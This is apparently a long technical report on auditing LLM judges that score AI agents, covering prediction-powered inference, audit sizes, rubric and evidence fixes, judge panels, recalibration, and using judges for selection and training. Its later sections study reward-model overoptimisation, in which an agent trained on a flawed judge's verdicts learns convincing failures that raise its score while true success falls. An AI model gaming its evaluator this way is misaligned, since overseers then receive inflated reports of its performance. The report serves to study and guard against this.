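This argument holds whether the judge's errors vary with the agent, the task, the writing style or anything else. GPT-6 Sol, which picked the wrong agent on the retail tasks of τ-bench, would be safe to use in this formula, though not very useful. The carried-over correction lacks this protection. In simulations by Fiedler, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true gap about 95% of the time, however much the judge's accuracy differed between the two models. However, the team needs labels from both models.

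The guarantee requires a random sample, and any errors in the reference labels carry through to the result. Choosing λ from a small audit also makes the interval too narrow. When Jiapeng Li simulated audits of 20 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 90% of the time, compared with about 94% for audits of 80 tasks. Li suggests treating 40 tasks as a rough minimum and using the slightly wider intervals of Student's t-distribution. The *evalstats* software, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels.

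### The limit on what a judge can save

The number of labels PPI++ saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the labels. Even with unlimited judged tasks, each label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. At that limit, 100 labels are worth 133 if the correlation is 0.5 and 196 if it is 0.7. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can beat this limit if the verdicts are pass-or-fail, the labelled sample is random, and the method does not model the content of the tasks.

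They also show that the judge can at most double the value of the labels when it agrees with them at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its tasks and the judge is wrong on 10% of them. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are failures, so its verdicts can't separate failures from successes very well. The limit can also be lower than double. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the judge agrees with the labels 80% of the time, the formula for ρ gives a factor of at most 1.6.

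In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the factor stayed below two except when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little, but the factor still stayed below two when the judged model was stronger than the judge.

The assumption most likely to fail for agents is that judging is as hard as doing the task. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this and give a looser limit for better judges. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, the limit is 2 / ε. The retailer's judge is wrong on 14% of agent A's attempts, while A fails 40% of them, so the limit is about 5.7. But the judge's actual correlation with the labels gives a factor of only 2.0, so even a fairly good judge may fall far short of the looser limit.

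*No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that tuning λ can be worse than using labels alone when there are few labels, because the error in estimating λ may outweigh the gain. Angelopoulos and colleagues had earlier described tuning as "essentially never worse". If λ is tuned on separate labels from those it is applied to, a rule of thumb is that the method helps only if ρ exceeds 1 / √(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of labelled items. The threshold is 0.35 for 20 items, 0.24 for 40 and 0.16 for 80. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends that ρ² be at least 0.4 for a judge to be worthwhile, and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

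### Why close pairs save even less

Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the few tasks where their results differ show which version is better, but the judge's mistakes on any task add noise to the comparison. For example, if both versions solve a task and the judge accepts only one, the judged difference is +1 or −1 when the true difference is 0.

Suppose the retailer's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% on both agents, and its errors on one agent are unrelated to its errors on the other. Suppose also that the agents' success rates are 60% and 65%, and that their outcomes differ on 25% of tasks. Using the verdicts then helps as much as having up to 100% more labels when estimating one agent's success rate, but only 52% more when comparing the two agents. With an FPR of 60%, the gains would be 14% and 8%.

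Jiapeng Li derives a general relation for a judge whose error rates are the same on two agents with similar success rates:

gain for the comparison = gain for one agent × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e).

Here r is the correlation between the two agents' outcomes on the same task, and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors on those outcomes. The gain shrinks as the agents' outcomes become more alike. Correlated errors help because they partly cancel when the team subtracts one verdict from the other. A judge whose error rates differ between the agents can do better or worse than this relation predicts.

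The measured gains were small. For pairs of coding-agent versions on SWE-bench, whose outcomes had a median correlation of 0.61, using the evaluator's verdicts was equivalent to having 8% more labels when comparing the two agents and 13% more when evaluating a single agent. For web agents on AgentRewardBench, whose outcomes were less alike, the gains were 30% for the comparison and 64% for a single agent. On τ-bench, the gain for the comparison was 4% on the airline tasks and 7% on the retail tasks.

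The web judges were also less accurate on the tasks that mattered most, those where the two agents' outcomes differed. Their J was 0.55 on these tasks and 0.67 on the rest. Labelling errors may explain some of that gap, since a wrong label can make two matching outcomes look different.

Using more judges helps only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two or two and a half independent ones, and that even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. On SWE-bench, averaging three judges' verdicts raised Jiapeng Li's estimated gain for comparisons from 8% to about 15%, but required running all three.

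### What audits achieved on real agents

The benchmark data already had labels for every attempt, so Jiapeng Li could simulate audits by drawing tasks at random, hiding the labels for the rest, and checking the estimate against the full results. The table gives the average full width of a 95% interval when the audit covers 80 tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench (points) | AgentRewardBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
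| Labels only | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| Plain PPI | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| PPI++ | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Extra labels where verdicts differ | 15.0 | 14.6 |

PPI++ narrowed the interval by about 5% on SWE-bench and 13% on AgentRewardBench. Plain PPI was worse than ignoring the judge on both, so tuning is essential with judges like these. The SWE-bench result fits the rule of thumb from *No Free Lunch*. The median correlation for comparisons was 0.21, which is just above the threshold for 80 tasks and below the threshold for 40. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the correlation was 0.14, so the judge would help only with more than 100 labelled tasks.

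Skipping the audit and relying on the judge alone would have been worse. The judge-only 95% intervals contained the reference difference in 80% of comparisons on SWE-bench and 77% on AgentRewardBench. These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for the judge's bias, so scoring more tasks only narrows them around the wrong value.

The effect on release decisions was clearest for the coding agents. Jiapeng Li had three judges compare 20 pairs of versions, and counted a version as an upgrade if the whole 95% interval for its lead was above zero. The tests established nine upgrades and left the other 11 pairs undecided. The three judges made 33 comparisons on those 11 pairs and declared an upgrade in eight of them. In three other comparisons, the judge missed an upgrade that the tests had established.

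One of the undecided pairs was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a later configuration with more reasoning effort and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent. The success rate on the tests changed by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini judged the new configuration 8.0 points better and GPT-6 Sol 9.6 points better, with both intervals excluding zero. The declared upgrades may have been real, since the test results favored the same configuration in six of the eight comparisons. But a team would have released those versions with more confidence than the evidence justified.

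These 11 disagreements in 60 comparisons don't by themselves show that the judges were biased. An impartial judge of the same accuracy would have disagreed with the tests about a third of the time, usually by missing real differences. On AgentRewardBench, 27 of the 29 disagreements were real differences that the judge left undecided. The unsupported upgrades on SWE-bench are more worrying because they may lead to a release, while a missed upgrade usually leads to more testing.

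High agreement with people doesn't prevent this. Arawjo gives the example of a real judge whose "substantial agreement" with human raters would have passed many validation checks. The raw scores produced a highly significant but false result, even though the analysis combined several judges and two people rated a random subset.

### How many tasks an audit needs

The required size depends mainly on how small a lead the team wants to detect. Let Δ be that lead and d the share of tasks on which the agents' outcomes differ. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead in a two-sided 5% test, the team needs about

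n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) × (1 − ρ²) / Δ²

labelled tasks, where ρ is the correlation between the judged and labelled differences, or 0 if there is no judge. This is the number for a claim about future tasks. If the claim is only about a fixed pool of N tasks, the requirement falls to 1 / (1/N + 1/n), because labelling the whole pool would settle the question exactly.

In Jiapeng Li's example, the agents' success rates are 5 points apart and their outcomes differ on 25% of tasks. The judge has a ρ of 0.46, the median on AgentRewardBench.

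| Claim about | Tasks to label without a judge | Tasks to label with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A pool of 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
| A pool of 500 tasks | 305 | 276 |
| Future tasks | 778 | 613 |

Each task needs a label for both agents, so 217 tasks need 434 labels. In the pool of 300, using the judge reduces the number of tasks to label by 15, or 7%. With the median SWE-bench correlation of 0.21, the reduction would be three tasks. The reduction is larger for future tasks, at 21%, but that calculation assumes the judge has scored a very large number of other tasks.

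A release decision is usually about future tasks, because users won't repeat the benchmark's tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so even labelling all of them would not give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point lead between agents like these, with or without the judge. Smaller leads take many more tasks to detect. Without a judge, detecting a 10-point lead takes 189 tasks, and detecting a 2-point lead takes about 4,900.

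The team won't know d in advance but can estimate it with a small pilot. Across the 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, d ranged from about 10% to 28%, so detecting a 5-point lead would take roughly 310 to 870 tasks. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a similar method for jointly choosing the numbers of human and judge ratings needed to reach a target chance of detection.

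### Choosing which tasks to label

Labelling only the tasks on which the judge's verdicts on the two agents differ saves labels, but it can misstate the gap between the agents if the judge misses real differences. Suppose verdicts differ on 75 of 300 tasks and true outcomes also differ on 75, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. Labelling the first group finds 40 real differences and misses 35. If B won 25 of those 35 and A won 10, the audit would understate B's lead by 5 percentage points.

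The bias disappears if the team labels some tasks from both groups and weights the results by group size. Jiapeng Li tested this method with extra labels for the tasks where verdicts differed. It did not beat PPI++ on a simple random sample, and on SWE-bench it was no better than ignoring the judge (see the table of audit results). A likely reason is that these judges miss many real differences, so the few labels from tasks with matching verdicts get large weights and add a lot of noise.

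Liu, Zou and colleagues (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026) found a similar pattern when estimating one average at a time, such as how often people prefer one response to another. Their simplest method sorts the items into ten groups by judge score, labels the same share of each group, and combines the group averages in proportion to group size. Adding the best correction of the kind used in PPI++ reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Labelling some groups more heavily sometimes helped more, but it could increase the error when the judge gave confident scores to items on which human verdicts varied. Kim shows that collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts poorly makes a study more efficient, but the team has to know where that is.

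For two agents, the equivalent would be to group tasks by whether the judge accepted only A's attempt, accepted only B's, or gave both the same verdict, and then label the same share of each group. This is simple and unbiased, and needs no λ. But Liu and colleagues did not test it on pairs of agents, and they found that more accurate scores for individual systems did not always make it easier to pick the best one.

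### When the team can't afford enough labels

A small audit can still be useful if the team reports the interval. With 80 labelled tasks from the pool of 300 in the sizing example, the margin of error without a judge is about 9 points, so a measured lead of 5 points for B has an interval from −4 to +14. This interval doesn't show that B is better, but it is enough to justify switching for work like the tasks in the pool if B costs half as much and the retailer can accept a success rate up to 5 points lower.

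If the team needs to know which agent is better, it can add tasks. This is easy when tests or a database check produce the labels automatically, and the team can then label every attempt and do without the judge. Adding tasks that only the judge scores helps much less. At a correlation of 0.46, even an unlimited number of them helps no more than having 27% more labels would.

Otherwise the team should withhold the claim and say that the evidence does not show which agent is better, which does not mean that they are equally good. Jiapeng Li suggests using the differences a judge finds between agents to decide which comparisons to audit. That is reasonable when a team has many candidates and few labels, but the judge can screen out the better agent. On the τ-bench retail tasks, a team that used GPT-6 Sol to choose candidates would probably have dropped Claude 3.5 Sonnet before anyone labelled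 its work.

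## Adjusting an evaluator so that it carries over better

A paired audit can show which of two agents is better, but a team that will score B every week still needs a judge that works on B, and it can try to repair the old one. Rewriting the rubric takes a few hours of staff time. Adding evidence or judges takes more computing, recalibrating requires labels for each new agent, and building a statistical model of the judge's biases requires thousands of human comparisons. Changes to the prompt mostly stop a judge from rejecting good work. Catching convincing failures, which matter most when the new agent is stronger, usually requires evidence that the judge didn't have.

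Every repair creates a new judge with unknown error rates. If the standard of success hasn't changed, the team can reuse the labels from A to measure those rates on A. The team still needs labels from B to find out whether the repair worked on B.

### Rewriting the rubric

The rubric should be adjusted before any statistical repair, because statistical repairs pull a judge's scores towards the reference labels and don't help if the labels measure the wrong thing. On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol penalised Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a habit that the database check ignores, because Jiapeng Li's prompt required the agent to follow the written policy. A team that cares only about the customer's outcome could replace that requirement with a short list of the policy rules that matter. If the team cares about the rule Claude broke, it should keep the prompt and change the labels so that breaking the rule counts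 as a failure.

Li did not rerun the judges with a revised prompt, so the benefit in that case is unknown. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, provide more direct evidence from text written by language models. They had a judge look for errors in 166 answers that were supposed to rest on retrieved passages, and varied whether it saw the question, the passages and a list of the kinds of error that count. Showing it the list removed an average of 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer, more than showing it the question or the passages, but the passages accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors. They adopted this breakdown after a broader, planned one failed to show the predicted pattern, so the result needs repeating.

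In another of their tests, the judge checked whether responses followed instructions. It wrongly marked 55% of satisfied requirements as violated when asked whether a response was good, and 41% when asked whether the response met every stated requirement. For the retailer, a better rubric might raise the TPR on B's work without changing the FPR much.

A team can only write rules about habits it has noticed, and it won't notice B's habits by reading A's conversations. So it should read some of B's conversations before rewriting the rubric, especially those where the judge and the label disagree. It should then measure the error rates on other conversations, because a rubric written around a few dozen examples will look better on those examples than on new ones.

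Some standards also contain requirements that a judge has no way to know. GPT-5.5 agreed with Jiapeng Li's coding judges rather than with the tests on 41 failed patches. For 18 of these, it noted that the tests might require something more specific than the issue described. A judge could not learn of such a requirement from better instructions for reading the issue.

### Showing the judge more evidence

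In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its sources didn't say. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the retrieved passages, it identified one that gave a price range per square foot.

Across 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking datasets, giving three judges the source document raised their balanced accuracy from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80, raising J from about 0.15 to 0.57. Without the document, the most expensive judge did far worse than the cheapest judge did with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much. A team with a weak judge should therefore check what information the judge is given before paying for a larger model.

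Higher average accuracy does not guarantee better transfer, because the judge may still make more mistakes on one agent than on another. In Kumar and colleagues' data on answers written by six models, showing the judge the source raised the share of human-marked errors it found by 15 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. For the model with the 44-point gain, the judge can have found at most 56% of the errors before it saw the source. So the source may have helped most where the judge was weakest, which would narrow the differences between models. But the gains alone don't show how much the share of errors found still differed between models, and they leave out correct work that the judge wrongly flagged.

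These gains also depend on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors. Under their preferred rule, seeing the source raised the overall share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule based on overlapping quotations, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because the judge had quoted so much of each answer.

Results from agents suggest that a full record is not enough. On τ-bench, Jiapeng Li's four judges could read every tool call and its result, with long results cut short, but each judge's errors still depended on the agent. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited the policy rule about tool calls in many of its rejections of Claude's successes, and more evidence about the database would not have removed that objection. The other three judges were too lenient towards Claude's failures. Their record showed what Claude had changed but not what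 the database should have contained at the end, so a list of the expected changes might have helped, though Li did not test this.

Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, describe an easy way to check whether a judge lacks evidence. They work at Meta, where judges help decide which code changes by AI agents reach human reviewers. They gave a language model the judge's material plus the outcome, and asked it to explain the outcome. On coding tasks with hidden tests, where the material was only a title, a summary and the patch, the model explained all 72 successes but could not explain 12 of 13 failures, because the failed patches looked correct. Two teams of engineers reviewed 25 unexplained failures without knowing the outcomes; one team recognised only two as incorrect, and the other only three. Rewording the judge's prompt is unlikely to help it catch failures that people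 can't see in the same material.

Tuning the prompt worked better when the judge could compare each patch with one that engineers had already accepted for the same task. In a test with only 13 failures, the share of failures that one judge caught rose from 38% to 73%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 99% to 90%.

But a reference solution can mislead a judge when a task has many good answers. In Kumar and colleagues' test on news summaries, showing the judge the original article raised its balanced accuracy from 0.57 to 0.77. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered it to 0.62, because the judge started to flag correct sentences that the reference summary didn't contain. It flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer improved accuracy. A retailer that showed the judge one of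 A's successful conversations as a reference might make transfer worse, since the judge could penalise B for solving the same problem differently.

A judge can also gather evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that run code, query a database or open a web page before deciding. Such a judge can discover that an agent announced a refund but never issued it. If a check fully settles whether the agent succeeded, its result is a reference label, and the team no longer needs the judge's verdict on that point.

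When the judge runs only some of the possible checks, which ones it runs may depend on the agent. It might query the database after a clumsy conversation but skip the query after a polished one. Requiring the same checks for every agent would remove that source of differential error. You et al. compared five of these active judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mostly measure average agreement with preferences, so they don't show whether active judges treat different agents more alike.

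### Combining several judges

If a team averages the verdicts of several judges, the panel's error in a comparison is the average of the judges' errors. If one judge overstates B's lead by 10 points and another understates it by 8, the panel overstates it by 1 point. If both overstate it, by 10 and 8 points, the panel overstates it by 9. Averaging helps only when the judges err in different directions, and the team needs labels for both agents to know whether they do.

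On τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o while the other three judges favoured Claude. Jiapeng Li combined the four judges' verdicts in several ways. The judges split two against two on 27% of conversations, so the results depended on how ties were counted. With ties counted as rejections, the panel misjudged the gap between the agents by 2.7 points on the airline tasks and 0.5 on the retail tasks, and Li could no longer detect any dependence on the agent. With ties counted as acceptances, the panel exaggerated Claude's retail lead by 8.3 points.

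The difference arises because the judges split on 31% of Claude's conversations but only 23% of GPT-4o's, so accepting ties raises Claude's judged rate by 8 points more. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities avoided ties and gave errors of about 1 point, though the results still depended somewhat on the agent. All three panels reached the same conclusions as the database check. But Li explored these rules after seeing the results, and a team without labels for both agents would not have known which tie rule to choose.

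On SWE-bench, the three judges all tended to favour stronger agents, so their errors did not cancel. A majority vote misjudged the gap between successive versions by 4.3 points on average, compared with 2.9, 3.3 and 5.1 points for the individual judges. Differential error was detectable in 11 of the 20 pairs, about as often as for a single judge. Averaging the judges' probabilities instead reduced the mean error to 3.0 points, no better than the best judge alone.

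Larger panels can have the same problem. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students and then judge one another's feedback. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Nearly all the judges were too lenient, so a majority vote only reduced the largest error in any model's estimated quality from 17.6 to 14.8 points.

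AICET got much better results with a *minority veto*, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. The largest error fell to 2.8 points. A veto makes a lenient panel stricter, but the right number of objections depends on how lenient the judges are towards the system they are scoring. If a stronger agent's failures draw fewer objections, a threshold that worked on A may be too lenient for B. A veto also gives a strict judge more influence. If one objection had been enough for a veto on τ-bench, the panel would have rejected everything GPT-6 Sol rejected, including 79% of successful conversations.

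A statistical model of each judge's TPR and FPR reduced AICET's largest error further, to 1.2 points. It required human labels for feedback from five models, which took about 200 hours of work. Only six models had human labels, so there were few systems for testing how well the method carries over.

### Recalibrating on the new agent

Another approach is to refit the judge to labelled work by the new agent. Shahidi and colleagues did this for an agent that proposes performance improvements to Meta's code. The judge dated from an earlier version of that agent's workflow. They labelled each proposed change by whether it was eventually merged or abandoned, which the company already recorded.

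The AutoRefine tool started with 125 training examples, set aside 19 whose outcomes the explaining model could not account for, and ran the judge on the other 106. Where the judge disagreed with the label, a language model compared the judge's reasoning with the explanation and proposed edits to the prompt. Every new reason to reject had to come with a new reason to accept, to keep the judge from becoming steadily stricter. After several rounds, the tool kept the prompt that did best on separate examples.

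The table shows the results on examples not used for tuning. Agreement is Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Work | Judge | Merged changes accepted | Abandoned changes rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current workflow | Old | 6 of 8 | 4 of 9 | 0.16 |
| Current workflow | Retuned | 8 of 8 | 5 of 9 | 0.51 |
| Older workflows | Old | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.50 |
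| Older workflows | Retuned | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | −0.02 |

The samples are tiny, and the 95% interval for the gain on current work runs from 0 to 0.74. A larger set of 43 current changes gave similar results, though the researchers had used 26 of them to choose the prompt. The retuned judge accepted 18 of the 20 merged changes, up from 12, which raised the TPR from 60% to 90%. It rejected only 12 of the 23 abandoned changes, up from 11, so the FPR stayed close to 50%.

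Neither judge could fairly compare the two versions of the agent, because the old judge was more accurate on the old version and the retuned judge on the new one. On the older changes, the retuned judge accepted five of eight merged changes and five of eight abandoned ones, so its J was zero. Recalibration is therefore more useful for tracking the new agent from now on than for deciding whether it beats its predecessor.

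Labels taken from a workflow, such as whether a change was merged or abandoned, may also not reflect the quality of the work. The explaining model could not account for 60% of the changes that were abandoned after review. When reviewers gave a reason, it was often that the change duplicated other work or had been replaced by something newer. Filtering mainly catches merged changes mislabeled as abandoned. When Shahidi and colleagues deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, the model set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes they had marked as abandoned, but kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes they had marked as merged. Bad work that looks good can therefore stay in the training data as an example of success.

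A team can also adjust the judge's probabilities without changing its prompt. Afrin and Shihab compared two common methods. *Temperature scaling* uses a single number to move every probability towards or away from 50%. *Platt scaling* adds a second number that shifts them all up or down. They fitted each method either on labels from another kind of task or on 16 labels from the target task. The table shows how often the adjusted probabilities were less accurate than the original ones.

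| Method | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The two figures the paper contrasts, 34% and 9%, differ in both the method and the labels. Within each method, target labels helped Platt scaling a lot and temperature scaling a little. The pattern held when Afrin and Shihab repeated the test on answers from a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B instead of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In that test, Platt scaling carried over from another task did harm in 24% of cases, and temperature scaling with 16 target labels did harm in 5%.

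Temperature scaling with target labels mostly stopped weak judges from being confidently wrong, but gave them little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Afrin and Shihab measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The original probabilities averaged 0.414. Temperature scaling improved this to 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would score by always answering 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in the study, started at 0.232. Platt scaling with 16 target labels improved its score to 0.180, while Platt scaling carried over from other tasks worsened it to 0.284.

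Neither method can fix a judge that scores B's convincing failures higher than its successes, because neither improves the ranking of the answers. Adjusting the scores without moving the pass threshold can also make decisions worse. In one test, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the share of answers above a fixed 50% threshold from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost of the resulting decisions by over 40%.

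These calibrations moved between tasks, not agents, but the results suggest that even a few labels from the new setting are useful. However, 16 labels are too few to report a success rate, because alone they would estimate B's rate only to within about 24 points.

### Adjusting for visible features

If a judge favours long answers or bullet points, a team might estimate that preference from earlier agents and subtract it from the new agent's score, without having to label the new agent's work. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind, called ANCHOR, for ranking chat models by human preference.

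ANCHOR works with comparisons between two answers. It gives each model a quality score, and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one model's answers. For a judge, it assumes that

log-odds of preferring the new model = c × (new quality − old quality) + (bias for the new answer − bias for the old answer).

Here c is the judge's *sensitivity*, or how strongly its verdicts respond to differences that matter to people. The bias depends only on observed features of the answers and their prompts, such as length and formatting. ANCHOR first estimates the older models' quality from human comparisons. It then uses the judge's verdicts on those models to estimate c and the bias. Finally, it finds the quality score that best explains the judge's verdicts on the new model.

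Suppose two models are equally good, c is 0.8, and the new model's longer answers add 0.5 to the log-odds. The judge will prefer the new model 62% of the time. If ANCHOR has learned the effect of length from older models, it will subtract the 0.5 and correctly estimate that the two are equal.

Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on data from Chatbot Arena, with about 23,000 comparisons by humans and 188,000 by language models. They treated each of 20 models in turn as new and hid its human comparisons. On average, ANCHOR placed the model 0.55 ranks from its position in the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. Its 95% intervals contained the human-based score for only 14 of the 20 models. The intervals did not cover uncertainty in the human scores, which may explain some of the misses. More verdicts from language models can't remove that uncertainty, because only human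 comparisons set the scale.

The method depends on two conditions that may not hold for agents. The judge must score work with the same listed features and quality the same way, whichever agent produced it. The new agent's features must also fall within the range that earlier agents covered, because otherwise the team is guessing how they will affect the judge's scores.

Claude's habit on τ-bench shows how each condition can fail. A team would probably list the length of a conversation and the number of tool calls, but might not think to count the turns that combine a message with a tool call. If the judge penalises this habit by 1.0 on the log-odds scale, it will prefer the new agent only 27% of the time over an equally good agent without the habit. With c again at 0.8, ANCHOR would treat the whole penalty as a difference in quality, divide it by 0.8, and estimate that people would prefer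 the new agent only 22% of the time. As with the carried-over correction, dividing by a number below 1 enlarges the error.

Adding the habit to the list might not solve the problem. Claude combined messages with tool calls far more often than GPT-4o did, so a model of the judge fitted mainly on agents like GPT-4o would have little or no data on conversations like Claude's. If every agent with the habit were also better than the agents without it, the team could not tell whether the habit or the quality was affecting the judge's scores, or how much each contributed. It would need earlier agents of varying quality both with and without the habit.

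ANCHOR also assumes that a judge's sensitivity is the same for every model. Jiapeng Li's coding judges got worse at telling successes from failures as the agents improved, even on the same issues. Pass-or-fail verdicts on code differ from preferences between chat answers, but a similar decline in sensitivity would make ANCHOR misjudge stronger models.

In simulations where the judge preferred longer answers but the feature list omitted length, Zhou and colleagues found that the new model could be ranked wrongly even though the overall order looked mostly right. They suggest using some human comparisons with the new model to limit such errors. For an agent, the team can do the equivalent by labelling a random sample of attempts and checking whether the adjusted scores are still too high or too low.

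## Evaluators used to train agents or to choose among their outputs

Teams also use evaluators to choose which of an agent's attempts to deliver, or to train the agent by rewarding high-scoring work. Both uses require more of an evaluator than scoring does, because they favour whatever it accepts, including failures it accepts by mistake. The delivered work, or the trained agent's work, then differs from the work the team used to calibrate the evaluator. So the evaluator can fail to transfer even if the team never switches models.

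### Choosing among attempts

Suppose agent A succeeds on 30% of attempts at a set of difficult requests, and the retailer's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures, so 27 of the 41 accepted attempts are correct, or about 66%. If the requests are about equally hard and the retailer reruns the agent on each one until the judge accepts an attempt, customers get a correct result about 66% of the time instead of 30%.

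Agent B also succeeds 30% of the time, but the judge's FPR on its work is 40%. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 27 successes and 28 failures, so only 49% of the accepted attempts are correct. B would look better than A to the retailer because its judged success rate is 55% instead of 41%, and it needs an average of 1.8 attempts to get one accepted, compared with 2.4 for A.

Many systems instead use *best-of-n* selection, in which they make a fixed number of attempts, n, and deliver the one with the highest score. This can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts are failures that the evaluator scores above everything else. They barely affect the agent's average score, and a calibration sample of 300 attempts would contain about three of them. But if the system makes 32 attempts at a task, there is a 28% chance that at least one is such a failure, in which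 case the system will deliver a failure.

### Training on the verdicts

Training repeats this selection many times. Suppose 14 of A's 70 failures are convincing and the judge always accepts them, while the other 56 are obvious and it always rejects them. The judge still accepts 90% of successes. In each round, the retailer trains A to produce each kind of work in proportion to the amount of it the judge accepted in the previous round.

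| Rounds of training | True success rate | Judged rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 41% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 93% | 100% |
| 5 | 56% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 | 43% | 96% | 100% |

The first round of training improves A by removing the plain failures. But the judge accepts every failure that remains, so the error rates measured before training no longer apply. Using them to correct the new judged success rate would give 105%, which is impossible. Further training raises A's score but makes A worse, because the judge rejects some successes but no convincing failures. Real training is less tidy, but experiments have also found that true performance rises and then falls.

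### Reward-model overoptimisation

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A *reward model* is an evaluator trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

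As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The change in gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

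Here α describes how much the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also led to higher gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far to optimise, given the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

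Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length even after extra length stops helping. Fresh labels should therefore delay the fall. If the team retrains the proxy at k evenly spaced points, and each stage behaves like the first, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it.

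Gao and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with the finding that judges accept more failures from stronger agents. When they optimised a model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. But they compared only two sizes, and they measured the error that optimisation adds rather than the error rates on each model's ordinary work. Their gold standard was also a model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

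### Verifiers trained on other agents' work

In the coding studies below, a *verifier* is an evaluator trained on labelled attempts to estimate the chance that a new attempt succeeded. The evidence is mixed on whether a verifier trained on one agent's attempts can choose well among another agent's.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a large loss when a verifier is trained only on other agents' attempts. The paper's coding agent, built on a Qwen model, solved 20.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and a perfect choice among eight attempts would have solved 37.8%. A verifier trained on a mixture of this agent's attempts and attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 27%. A verifier trained only on the GPT and Claude attempts levelled off at around 22%, barely better than a single attempt. Part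 of the loss may come from having less data, since GPT and Claude supplied only about a third of the successful attempts in the mixture.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found almost no loss in selection. They trained verifiers for two Qwen3-Coder agents on each agent's own attempts, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on both. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between a score and the actual success rate at that score.

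| Agent | Verifier trained on | AUC | Calibration error | Issues solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Its own attempts | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
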